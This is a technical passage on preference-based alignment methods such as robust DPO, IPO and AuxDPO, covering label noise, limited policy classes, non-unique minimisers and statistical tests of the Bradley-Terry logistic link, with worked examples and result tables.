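When all the labels for a pair agree, no finite margin m minimises the robust DPO loss. The loss simplifies to −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), and the second term keeps falling as m grows. At ε = 0.05 the weight in the gradient is σ(−m) + 0.056, so it never drops below 0.056, whereas under DPO it approaches zero. Robust DPO therefore gives every label more weight than DPO does at the same margin, including the wrong ones. It can correct for errors across many labels if the right ones outnumber the wrong ones, but it makes the problem of certain preferences worse.

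The correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. By that bound, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs without errors. The factor is 1.2 at an error rate of 5% and 25 at 40%.

One can also put the link with errors directly into the likelihood, which gives the loss −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)]. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this is a biased estimate of the DPO loss, but that doesn't seem a serious fault, since with unlimited votes and the right ε its minimum is at the true reward difference. The loss also largely ignores labels that are very implausible under the policy. At a margin of −5, the weight on a label is 0.11, compared with 0.99 under DPO. Cao and colleagues build RE-PO on this likelihood and estimate the error rate during training, with a separate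 rate for each annotator if the dataset records who gave each label.

### How the corrections performed

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment from the DPO paper. They kept only pairs whose sentiment scores clearly differed, then reversed 40% of the labels at random. They also trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding errors, assuming ε = 0.1. Cao and colleagues later compared the same losses on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against reference answers.

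| Test | DPO | IPO | cDPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% errors: mean reward after 1,000 steps (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B: improvement in win rate over the starting model, % (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 45.8 | – | 39.2 | 51.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B: length-adjusted win rate, % (Cao and colleagues) | 28.5 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
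| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B: length-adjusted win rate, % (Cao and colleagues) | 40.8 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 37.3 |

Robust DPO matches DPO trained on clean labels in the film-review test, which suits it very well because errors occur at a constant rate that the team knows. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, who added no errors, robust DPO does slightly worse than DPO on one model and clearly worse on the other. RE-PO raises DPO's scores in that comparison to 35.5% and 44.1%, although these are its developers' own results.

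In the film-review test, PPO with a reward model trained on the faulty labels averaged a reward of 0.78, below DPO's 0.88. Individual rewards varied widely, but using a separate reward model did not visibly protect against the faulty labels.

IPO's low score in the same test may partly reflect the setting of β. Random label errors at rate ε multiply every win rate's distance from ½ by 1 − 2ε. Because IPO is linear in win rates, its best policy is then the same as it would be with clean labels and β raised to β/(1 − 2ε). With 40% errors, this is five times the chosen β, and a smaller setting would compensate, given enough data.

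### Squared loss against logistic loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) compared the logistic loss of DPO with the squared loss of IPO more directly in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They used each loss to train a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the initial model. Quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. In the logistic runs it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while in the squared-loss runs it held steady.

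By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap had reached about 73 under DPO and about 5 under IPO. At β = 0.1, a gap of 73 is a margin of 7.3, where the policy gives the recorded label a probability of 99.9% and the logistic curve is nearly flat.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference through *curvature*, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes with the margin *m*. If the curvature is high, a policy whose loss is close to the minimum must have margins close to the best ones. Their bound on the distance between the trained policy and the best one grows as curvature shrinks. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, 2 in their measurements. The logistic loss has curvature σ(m)σ(−m), which had fallen to 0.0007 by the end of the DPO run.

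The experiment is good evidence that IPO tolerates long training better than DPO, at least for one small model on one task, but it doesn't show that IPO would beat a DPO run stopped at its peak. Likelihood displacement also occurred under both losses, with preferred and rejected responses both becoming less likely, though the fall was much smaller with IPO's squared loss. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO leads DPO only after win rates are adjusted for length, and its raw win rates are slightly lower on both models.

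### What IPO gives up

A margin of p − ½ implies a choice model in which vote shares rise linearly with the reward difference. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. If people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, each margin is 0.4. The margins add up to 0.8, so people would have to choose A over C 130% of the time, which is impossible. IPO is easier to defend as a way of maximising win rates than of recovering rewards.

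A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. With enough votes, DPO finds the same gap between A and B as between B and C, however often each response is sampled. IPO's gaps change with the sampling because it relies on win rates. If 80% of the sampled responses are A and the rest divide equally between B and C, IPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of C over B by 5.3. If 80% are C and the rest divide equally between A and B, it multiplies them by 9.3, because the win rates of B and C differ more against C than against A.

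Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when this dependence can also change the order. They prove that IPO keeps the right order under any sampling if preferences are *strongly transitive*, which means that when A ranks above B and B above C, people choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. Both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's equal-noise model satisfy this condition.

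Without it, no fixed way of sampling always puts the best response first. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. With equal sampling, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 60%, counting each response's comparison with itself as a draw. IPO and DPO therefore both favour B, even though A beats both B and C. If 60% of sampled responses are A and 20% each are B and C, A's average becomes 54% and B's 52%, so IPO favours A. Chen, He and colleagues prove that when one response beats every other, some way of sampling always puts it first, though finding it requires some knowledge of the preferences.

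Sampling also affects the result when developers train in rounds and the latest policy generates the responses for the next round. The pooled preferences of the three groups in the previous section form a cycle with majorities of 63.6%. For this cycle, a condition derived by Chen, He and colleagues implies that repeated IPO with a fixed, uniform reference policy is unstable for any β below about 0.08. The policy then keeps circling among the three answers instead of settling on equal probabilities. If developers also replace the reference policy with the latest policy after every round, training on this cycle is unstable at any β. Under the same procedure, the policy converges on the top response alone if the preferences form a strict and strongly transitive order.

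To test these predictions, the team built preference probabilities from the ratings in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, and calculated the successive policies without training a language model. Across 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, stronger updates and closer tracking of the latest policy increased both oscillation and concentration. The team also found both patterns when analysing DPO.

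## When the policy class cannot express the reward

DPO can go wrong even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, because a real network cannot produce every policy. A network with 8 billion parameters cannot set the probabilities of all possible responses independently. The policies it can produce form its *policy class*. Each policy has one implied reward, so a limited policy class also limits the rewards DPO can learn.

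### Projection onto implied rewards

Gopalan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) assume a correct logistic link and unlimited votes. They show that DPO then minimises the KL divergence between true and predicted votes, weighted by how often raters compared each pair, just as it does with a wrong link. The predictions don't match the votes because no policy in the class implies the true rewards, which would reproduce the votes exactly. With a wrong link, by contrast, there may be no rewards that reproduce the votes through the logistic curve.

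The paper describes this as a *projection*. The true reward is a point in a space with one dimension for each response, and the rewards that the policy class can imply form a surface in that space. DPO picks the point on the surface closest to the true reward, as measured by the weighted divergence. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it regardless of how often each pair appears, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses. If the true reward is off the surface, the closest point depends on the comparison counts.

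### One parameter and three responses

The paper's main example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

For any θ, A's margin over C is βθ, and so is C's margin over B. The implied reward of C is therefore halfway between those of A and B, although C has the lowest true reward. A positive θ makes A the most likely response and B the least likely, and a negative θ does the opposite.

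Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters choose A 73.1% of the time, so DPO sets A's margin over C to about 1, which means θ = 0.1 if β = 10. But raising θ also makes B, the best response, less likely, and the average reward falls to 0.968.

Changing the comparison counts changes the policy, even when the raters stay the same. The last column of the table is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

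| Comparisons, with β = 10 | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Almost all A–C | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| 50 A–C, 5 A–B, 5 B–C | 0.040 | 34.7% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| All three equally often | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Almost all A–B | −0.050 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 1.017 | 1.009 |
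| Almost all B–C | −0.200 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| (Best policy in the class) | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.018 | 1.009 |

When each pair is compared equally often, DPO correctly makes B the most likely response and comes close to the best policy in the class. When almost all comparisons are between B and C, it also favours B but moves about four times too far, so the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

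Solving for the point at which θ changes sign shows that the reversal, in which DPO favours A over B, occurs only if the number of A–C comparisons exceeds the sum of twice the number of A–B comparisons and 1.65 times the number of B–C comparisons. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, A–C comparisons must make up more than 65% of the data.

The changes in the table are small because β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference. At β = 1, a dataset made up almost entirely of A–C comparisons gives θ = 1 and an average reward of only 0.85. These policies minimise the loss exactly, so the failure, unlike likelihood displacement, does not depend on the training algorithm.

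Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model can give each response its own score. With unlimited votes, the reward model recovers the differences between the rewards 1, 2 and 0, however often each pair is compared, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. The second stage then finds θ = −0.053. The resulting policy cannot have a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is in the class and its penalty is zero.

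### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose *AuxDPO* to bring DPO closer to this result without a separate reward model. It gives each response y an extra trainable number, δ(y), and adds the difference to the margin:

m_θ + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l).

If these offsets could take any values, they could explain all the votes by themselves and leave θ undetermined. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's choice of policy, at least for policies near the reference. For a single prompt the condition is

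Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇log π_ref(y) is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters, at the reference policy. The left side is the change in the gradient of the expected reward that would result from adding δ to the rewards. If it is zero, the policy has no reason to move differently. The offsets that satisfy the condition form what linear algebra calls a *null space*.

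In the example the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition becomes δ(A) = δ(B). A small change in θ moves probability between A and B and leaves C almost unchanged, so an equal bonus for A and B gives no reason to change θ. Let c be the size of this bonus relative to C. To match the votes, A must be 1 above C and B must be 2 above C:

βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2.

The solution is c = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. At β = 10, θ is −0.05, close to the best value of −0.053. The margins now fit all the votes exactly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the answer.

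AuxDPO relies on the policy staying near the reference, and the paper's guarantee applies only when β is large enough. The paper does not state the β used in its simulations of the example, but its DPO results match β = 1. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20, while the best policy in the class has θ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moves θ only about half the distance to its best value. It still beats DPO, which lowers the average reward to 0.90 with counts of 50, 5 and 5. IPO and DPOP lower it to 0.97 with the same counts.

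For a language model, AuxDPO stores an offset for each of the two responses in every preference pair. It replaces the exact condition with a penalty on the squared length of the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y) over the responses in the data. For large models, the team calculated this penalty separately for each batch and added a small term to help keep the offsets from shrinking to zero.

That extra term points to a gap between the theory and the implementation. The null space is large when it covers every possible response, but the data contain far fewer responses than the network has parameters. The gradients of those responses are then probably linearly independent, so only zero offsets would satisfy the condition exactly. Ordinary DPO could also fit every margin in the data, at least in the paper's local approximation. The offsets in the large-model experiments may therefore act partly as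 regularisation, fitting part of each label so that the policy has to change less.

### How AuxDPO performed

In the main experiment, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on a version of the public preference dataset UltraFeedback with about 340,000 pairs. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, chemistry and history, and compared each model's generated answers with the correct ones. In a separate experiment, they trained on 80% of MMLU-Pro, with the correct answer as the preferred response and a wrong one as the rejected response, and tested on the rest.

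| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback improved the model's overall score slightly but made it worse in several subjects. In history, for example, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO.

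The team also added two smaller models and measured how often each model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO had the best result in most of these tests, but not all. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, IPO improved accuracy by 14.6% relative to the base model and AuxDPO by 12.5%.

These gains are large, but they are only indirect evidence for the theory. MMLU-Pro tests whether answers are correct, not whether the policy has recovered the reward behind UltraFeedback's labels, and the comparison does not include two-stage RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is supposed to approach. For more direct evidence, the team froze different parts of each network. They reported that AuxDPO's advantage was significant when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, which is where a limited policy class should matter most.

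AuxDPO also needs more memory. On most of the eight processors used for the 8-billion-parameter model, it took about 82 GiB, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### Limited policies and limited reward models

In two-stage RLHF, both the policy and the reward model can be too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare two-stage RLHF with DPO for each combination of limited and adequate networks. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and unlimited data, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

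| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | Equal |
| No | No, and one can express more rewards than the other | Depends on the case |

The fourth row follows from how DPO works. If both methods search the same set of rewards with the same loss, they find the same reward, and DPO's policy is already the best policy for its implied reward. In the three-response example, a reward model that also had to put C halfway between A and B would lead to the same mistake as DPO.

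A reward model may realistically be too small. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT. A reward model may also realistically be capable while the policy is limited, because the reward model has the easier task of scoring a complete response once, while the policy has to choose each token according to how well the response is likely to continue.

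The best policy therefore needs a value for each token that depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Suppose β = 1 and a response can end in two ways after its first token, with rewards of 0 and 2. If the reference policy chooses the two endings equally often, the value of the first token is log(½e⁰ + ½e²), or 1.43. If it chooses the better ending only 10% of the time, the value falls to 0.49, although the rewards have not changed.

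Shi and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and a dataset about safe responses. Another GPT-2-large model, trained to score harmlessness, supplied the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used an online version of DPO, which samples new pairs from the policy as it trains.

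RLHF did better than DPO when it used the true reward and the policy was limited. DPO did better when the reward model was limited, even with a limited policy. The team attribute DPO's advantage when both were limited to an especially weak reward model. The results are clear at small scale, but freezing layers may not reproduce the limits of a much larger network.

Sampling new pairs can help DPO because it changes the comparison counts. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO beats both other methods when the reward model and the policy share the same limits. But if only the policy is limited, better sampling may not close the gap with RLHF. In the three-response example, pairs sampled from a nearly uniform policy give θ = −0.043, close but not equal to the best value.

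They also cite the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper, where DPO beat PPO, as a case of a weak reward model limiting RLHF. A weak reward model can explain only part of the result, since DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores.

The methods can differ even if neither network is too limited, because a reward may be easier than a policy to learn from a small dataset. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with d features, of which only k affect the part of the reward that has to be learned. A reward model can use this simple structure, but the policy's token values mix the reward with the reference policy, so they can depend on all d features.

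With n preference pairs, the error of DPO's implied reward is at least proportional to d/n, while the reward model's error is at most proportional to √(k log d / n), ignoring minor factors. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, these expressions give 0.20 for DPO and 0.08 for the reward model at n = 5,000, but 0.01 and 0.02 at n = 100,000, where the bounds no longer show an advantage for RLHF. The result therefore applies to small datasets, and only if the reward model's training method favours solutions with few active features. In the team's experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models also outperformed DPO's implied rewards as the data became scarcer.

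### Errors that both methods share

Two-stage RLHF normally fits its reward model with the same logistic loss as DPO, so a wrong link, pooled disagreement and mistaken labels affect both, as does a weakness of the loss itself. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for restricted model classes, a nearly minimal logistic loss does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. Suppose two responses are so similar that no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. A model that scores them equally has a loss of 0.693, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. The losses are almost identical, but only the best model ranks the pair correctly. This is a worst case that puts all the data on one pair, and the order of such similar responses often matters little. Mohri and Zhong's proposed remedy is to require a larger margin when the responses differ more in meaning.

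A stronger claim appears in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if every preference pair satisfies

log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β.

If the true reward difference is 1 and β = 0.1, the right side is −10, so the condition fails if the reference policy gives the loser a log-probability more than 10 higher than the winner's.

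This condition determines whether the best RLHF policy makes the winner more likely than the loser, but it does not seem to determine whether DPO and RLHF agree. If the reference policy favours the loser by 15 in log-probability, the KL-penalised objective moves the gap by 1/0.1 = 10, so the best RLHF policy still favours the loser by 5. With a tabular policy and enough votes, DPO gives the same gap. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also prefers the loser in this case and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. DPO's derivation needs only the reward difference and never requires the winner to be more likely.

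The paper identifies a real problem, but it is the one Chen and colleagues described in their work on preference rankings, and RLHF has it too. The proposed solution, *constrained preference optimisation*, adds constraints that push the policy to favour the preferred response outright. A developer may want this, but it changes the goal of RLHF instead of making DPO a better approximation to it.

### Several policies with the same loss

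Unlike the three-response policy, which was too constrained to fit the votes, a tabular policy is so flexible that the votes may not determine it. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the DPO loss can then have several minimisers, only one of which is the best policy for the true reward.

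Suppose a reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, β = 1, and raters compare only A with B. They choose A 73.1% of the time, so DPO's loss is lowest when A is e times as likely as B. All the following policies meet this condition.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| 48.7% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% |

Hong and colleagues prove that if some response never appears in the data, any minimiser of the loss is one of many. The same is true if the responses fall into groups and raters never compare responses from different groups, because the data then do not determine the odds between the groups. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the sampling covers every response, the best RLHF policy is the only solution. If the sampling misses some responses,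 some solutions give the sampled responses arbitrarily small probabilities.

No real dataset covers every possible response, so for a tabular policy the DPO loss never has a unique minimiser in practice. This doesn't contradict the proof that DPO and RLHF are equivalent, because the votes on A and B are consistent with many classes of rewards. Two-stage RLHF has the same gap in its data, but its reward model has to give C some score, and the KL penalty then applies to C as well. If that score lies between those of A and B, the best policy gives C a probability between 21% and 42%. DPO's loss allows anything from 0% to almost 100%.

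As a solution, Hong and colleagues model the probability that a response is the best of all possible responses as proportional to exp(reward). Under their assumptions, the ideal version of this model has a unique best fit. Calculating it would require summing over every response, so their practical loss compares each winner with its loser and with a sample of responses to other prompts. Without that extra sample, the loss is the same as DPO's. They report better benchmark results than DPO, but the practical loss covers only a tiny share of possible responses, so the uniqueness guarantee doesn't carry over exactly.

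In a real network, the shared parameters also affect the probabilities of responses that raters never saw. The one-parameter policy is an extreme case, since votes on A and C alone fix the probability of B. The result is unique, but B's probability comes from how the policy ties the responses together, and in that example it moves in the wrong direction.

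## Testing the logistic link on preference data

An engineer can test the logistic link by collecting repeated votes on each pair among three responses, by plotting win rates against fitted score differences, or by checking which curve best predicts new votes. The effects are small, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so existing data are rarely enough to tell whether the link is logistic.

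### Log-odds around a triangle

The most direct test needs three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and many independent votes on each of the three pairs. The engineer converts the vote shares to log-odds, then adds the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sum is zero apart from sampling error. For a pair with n votes and a vote share of p, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1−p)).

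If raters follow a probit link and three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds for the 0–2 pair exceed the sum of the log-odds for the two adjacent pairs by 0.42. With n votes on each pair, the squared standard errors are 7.5/n for each adjacent pair and 45/n for the 0–2 pair, so the standard error of the gap is √(60/n). A gap of 0.42 equals two standard errors when n is 4 × 60/0.42², or about 1,340. With that many votes, the estimated gap still falls short of two standard errors half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 2,700 votes on each pair.

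Other evenly spaced rewards don't make the test much easier.

| Rewards | Departure from additivity | Votes needed on each pair | Expected votes for the worst response over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.054 | 22,800 | 3,600 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.42 | 1,340 | 30 |
| 0, 1.2, 2.4 | 0.72 | 1,110 | 9 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 | 1.33 | 1,740 | 2 |

When the responses are close, the two links make almost the same predictions. When they are far apart, the worst response hardly ever beats the best, so its log-odds are very uncertain. (The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable with so few upsets.)

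Cycles are much easier to detect than a probit link. When the three groups are pooled, their majorities of 63.6% form a cycle whose log-odds sum to 1.67, and about 19 votes on each pair are enough to detect it. A study with 50 votes on each pair would probably detect this cycle but miss a probit link.

If the log-odds don't add, the vote shares can show whether a different link could fit. Suppose majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Under any strictly increasing link, A's share against C must then be higher than both A's share against B and B's share against C. If it isn't, no such link can fit. If it is, some link fits this triangle of comparisons, but several triangles are needed to show that the same link fits them all.

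### When each pair has few labels

With one vote on each pair, every estimated log-odds is infinite. Cycles still provide a test, because the Bradley-Terry model makes both directions around a triangle equally likely. Suppose probit raters compare responses A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. In 2.5% of triangles, two small upsets (A beats B and B beats C) occur while C beats A as expected. The opposite cycle, which needs only one large upset (A beats C), occurs in 1.6%. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 2,300 such triangles. The engineer also needs separate evidence of which response is best to tell the two directions apart. Pairs taken from a single rater's ranking can't be used for this test because they never form a cycle.

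Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a formal test for larger sets of items. It estimates a strength π_i for each item and checks whether

(π_i + π_j) P(i beats j) − π_i

is zero for every pair, as it is under the Bradley-Terry model. The test statistic adds up estimates of the squares of these quantities. Estimating a square without bias requires two different votes on the same pair, so the test cannot use a dataset with one label per pair. To decide how large a statistic counts as a failure, one can simulate data from many random Bradley-Terry models, with the same number of comparisons as the real data, and take the 95th percentile.

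With n items and k votes on every pair, the smallest departure the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). The test therefore suits leaderboards, which compare many models, better than preference data, where the items are the responses to a single prompt and there are usually only a few. Small departures can matter. Makur and Singh construct examples in which a departure proportional to 1/√n makes the Bradley-Terry ranking disagree with the ranking by average win rate.

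Wills and colleagues, who proposed triangle-curl, leave the problem of estimating it from data to future work.

### Win rates against fitted scores

An engineer can plot win rates even when each pair has only one label, by pooling pairs from different prompts. They fit a reward model or DPO policy to part of the data, group the held-out pairs by fitted score difference, and calculate how often the higher-scoring response wins in each group. If the logistic link holds, these win rates should follow the logistic curve.

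Labelling errors make the points level off below 100%. A probit link makes them rise slightly too fast at large differences, but in the example above the fitted and true vote shares differ by only 0.8 percentage points.

Overfitting can make a correct link look wrong. If the model's score differences are twice as large as they should be, pairs with a fitted difference of 4 really differ by 2, so the higher-scored response wins 88% of the time instead of the predicted 98%. Rescaling the scores corrects this uniform error, but random errors in individual scores also flatten the curve of win rate against score difference. Display order also complicates the test, and Frauen and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate term for it.

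The plot can also look perfect when no single score can account for the preferences. In the three-group cycle, the fitted scores are all equal, so every pair has a score difference of 0. If the order within each pair is random, the first response wins half the time, as the logistic curve predicts.

### Isotonic regression on five points

*Isotonic regression* finds the never-decreasing curve closest to the data, so the link need not be chosen in advance. The usual method is the *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm. The table shows how it works on five groups of 100 pairs.

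| Score difference | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 55% | 70% | 62% | 58% | 90% |
| After the first merger | 55% | 66% | 66% | 58% | 90% |
| Final fit | 55% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 90% |

The win rate falls from 70% to 62%, so the algorithm replaces both values with their average, 66%. The next value, 58%, is lower still, so the algorithm replaces all three with their average, 63.3%. The last value is higher, so the algorithm stops. Averaging gives the best fit under both squared error and logistic loss.

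When the two responses swap places, a link must give win rates that add up to 100%, so the calculation also includes each group in reverse. For example, the first group's 55% win rate at 0.2 becomes 45% at −0.2. If the first win rate had been 45%, its reverse would have been 55% at −0.2, and the algorithm would have merged the two into a tie at 50%.

### The isotonic Bradley-Terry model

Isotonic regression needs score differences, but the scores depend on the assumed link. The isotonic Bradley-Terry model, which Yamasaki proposed in August 2026, therefore alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the link. It first fits scores with the logistic link. It then fits an increasing curve to the score differences, adjusts the scores to suit the new curve, and repeats these two steps. No step increases the training error, but the process may not reach the best overall solution. Too many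 rounds cause overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by cross-validation.

The tests used one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. The table gives the average squared error in predicted win rates for pairs of opponents that were not in the training data.

| Sport | Pairs used for training | Bradley-Terry | Isotonic Bradley-Terry |
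|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 10% | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| Football | 90% | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Baseball | 10% | 0.141 | 0.136 |
| Baseball | 90% | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Tennis | 10% | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| Tennis | 30% | 0.402 | 0.340 |
| Tennis | 90% | 0.254 | 0.253 |

With plenty of data, the free curve gave no real improvement in football or baseball. In tennis it helped over a wider range. Yamasaki suggests this might reflect a wrong logistic link, but acknowledges that this is hard to verify. Overfitting seems more likely, because the data contained only 2,944 matches among 457 players, and at every training size both models did worse in tennis than predicting 50% for every match, which can never give an error above 0.25.

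Simulations support this caution. With little data, the free curve improved predictions even when the true link was logistic. With more data, it improved them only when the true link was not logistic. It usually improved the ranking whether or not the true link was logistic, so a better ranking is not evidence against the logistic link.

### Comparing curves on new votes

The most general test fits the scores separately under a logistic, a probit and a free increasing curve, then compares the likelihood that each gives to held-out votes. If the logistic link is wrong, another curve should predict these votes better. The votes must be held out because the free curve can take the logistic shape, so it can fit the training data at least as well even when the logistic link is correct.

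The correct curve may predict held-out votes only slightly better than the logistic curve. For probit raters with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best logistic fit loses only 0.0005 in log-likelihood per vote. Even with perfectly fitted curves, it would take about 14,000 held-out votes for the total difference to reach two standard errors. The free curve can also predict a probability of exactly 0, which makes the log-likelihood minus infinity if that outcome occurs. This happened often in Yamasaki's experiments, though limiting the curve to, say, 0.5% to 99.5% would avoid it.

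When each prompt has only one pair of responses, a tabular policy can match any vote share under any link. Different links lead to different predictions only because a real network shares parameters across prompts, so comparing them tests the link and the network together.

Using several tests can help to identify the cause of a failure.

| Cause | Log-odds for the best and worst responses | Plot of win rates | Curve likely to predict best |
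|---|---|---|---|
| Probit noise | Larger than the sum of the other two | Slightly too steep at large differences | Probit |
| Random label errors | Smaller than the sum | Levels off below 100% | Free curve |
| Majorities that form a cycle | No consistent best or worst | Can look correct | None fits well |
| Overfitted scores | Not affected | Too flat | Free curve |

### Repeated choices by language models

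The strongest evidence against a single score comes from language models, which can answer the same question many times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

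The team measured violations of strong transitivity, in which A beats C less often than A beats B or B beats C. They estimated how many violations chance alone would produce by simulating choices from a curve fitted without assuming its shape. The observed violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task, and for every combination when the team held the wording and order constant. A single score with independent noise satisfies strong transitivity under any increasing link, so replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve would not remove these violations.

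Passing the test would not prove that a single score exists. The raters in the earlier example who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time, would pass it.

The violations may still affect only a minority of comparisons. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 5.7% of all triples violated strong transitivity, as did 13.8% of the triples that included Denver.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings. They compared three ways of predicting choices on held-out pairs: the standard Bradley-Terry model, a version that sometimes chooses at random, and a mixture of up to five such models. The random choices affect the link in the same way as labelling errors. The mixture predicted choices at least as well as the other two in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

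This explanation seems incomplete, because in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ranking even though the earlier test had found significant violations. Noise correlated between items could be responsible, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate it from multiple rankings. Also, the items were not alternative responses to a prompt, so the results don't show how often the same problem affects labels for DPO.

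### Counts of cycles

A count of cycles is hard to interpret when each pair is judged only once. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama 3 models to judge responses from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and counted a case of intransitivity whenever a judge chose A over B and B over C but not A over C. Such a cycle is a real inconsistency if the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, but some cycles are expected if its answers vary. Independent votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model form a cycle in 13% of sets of three responses when the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and in 25% when the rewards are equal.

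Other work on cycles doesn't measure how often raters produce them. To test whether a model can learn cycles, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) creates them from UltraFeedback by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates the probability of a majority cycle if labellers' rankings are random. With three labellers, three responses and all rankings equally likely, the probability is 1 in 18, but real rankings are not random in this way.

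### Votes by people

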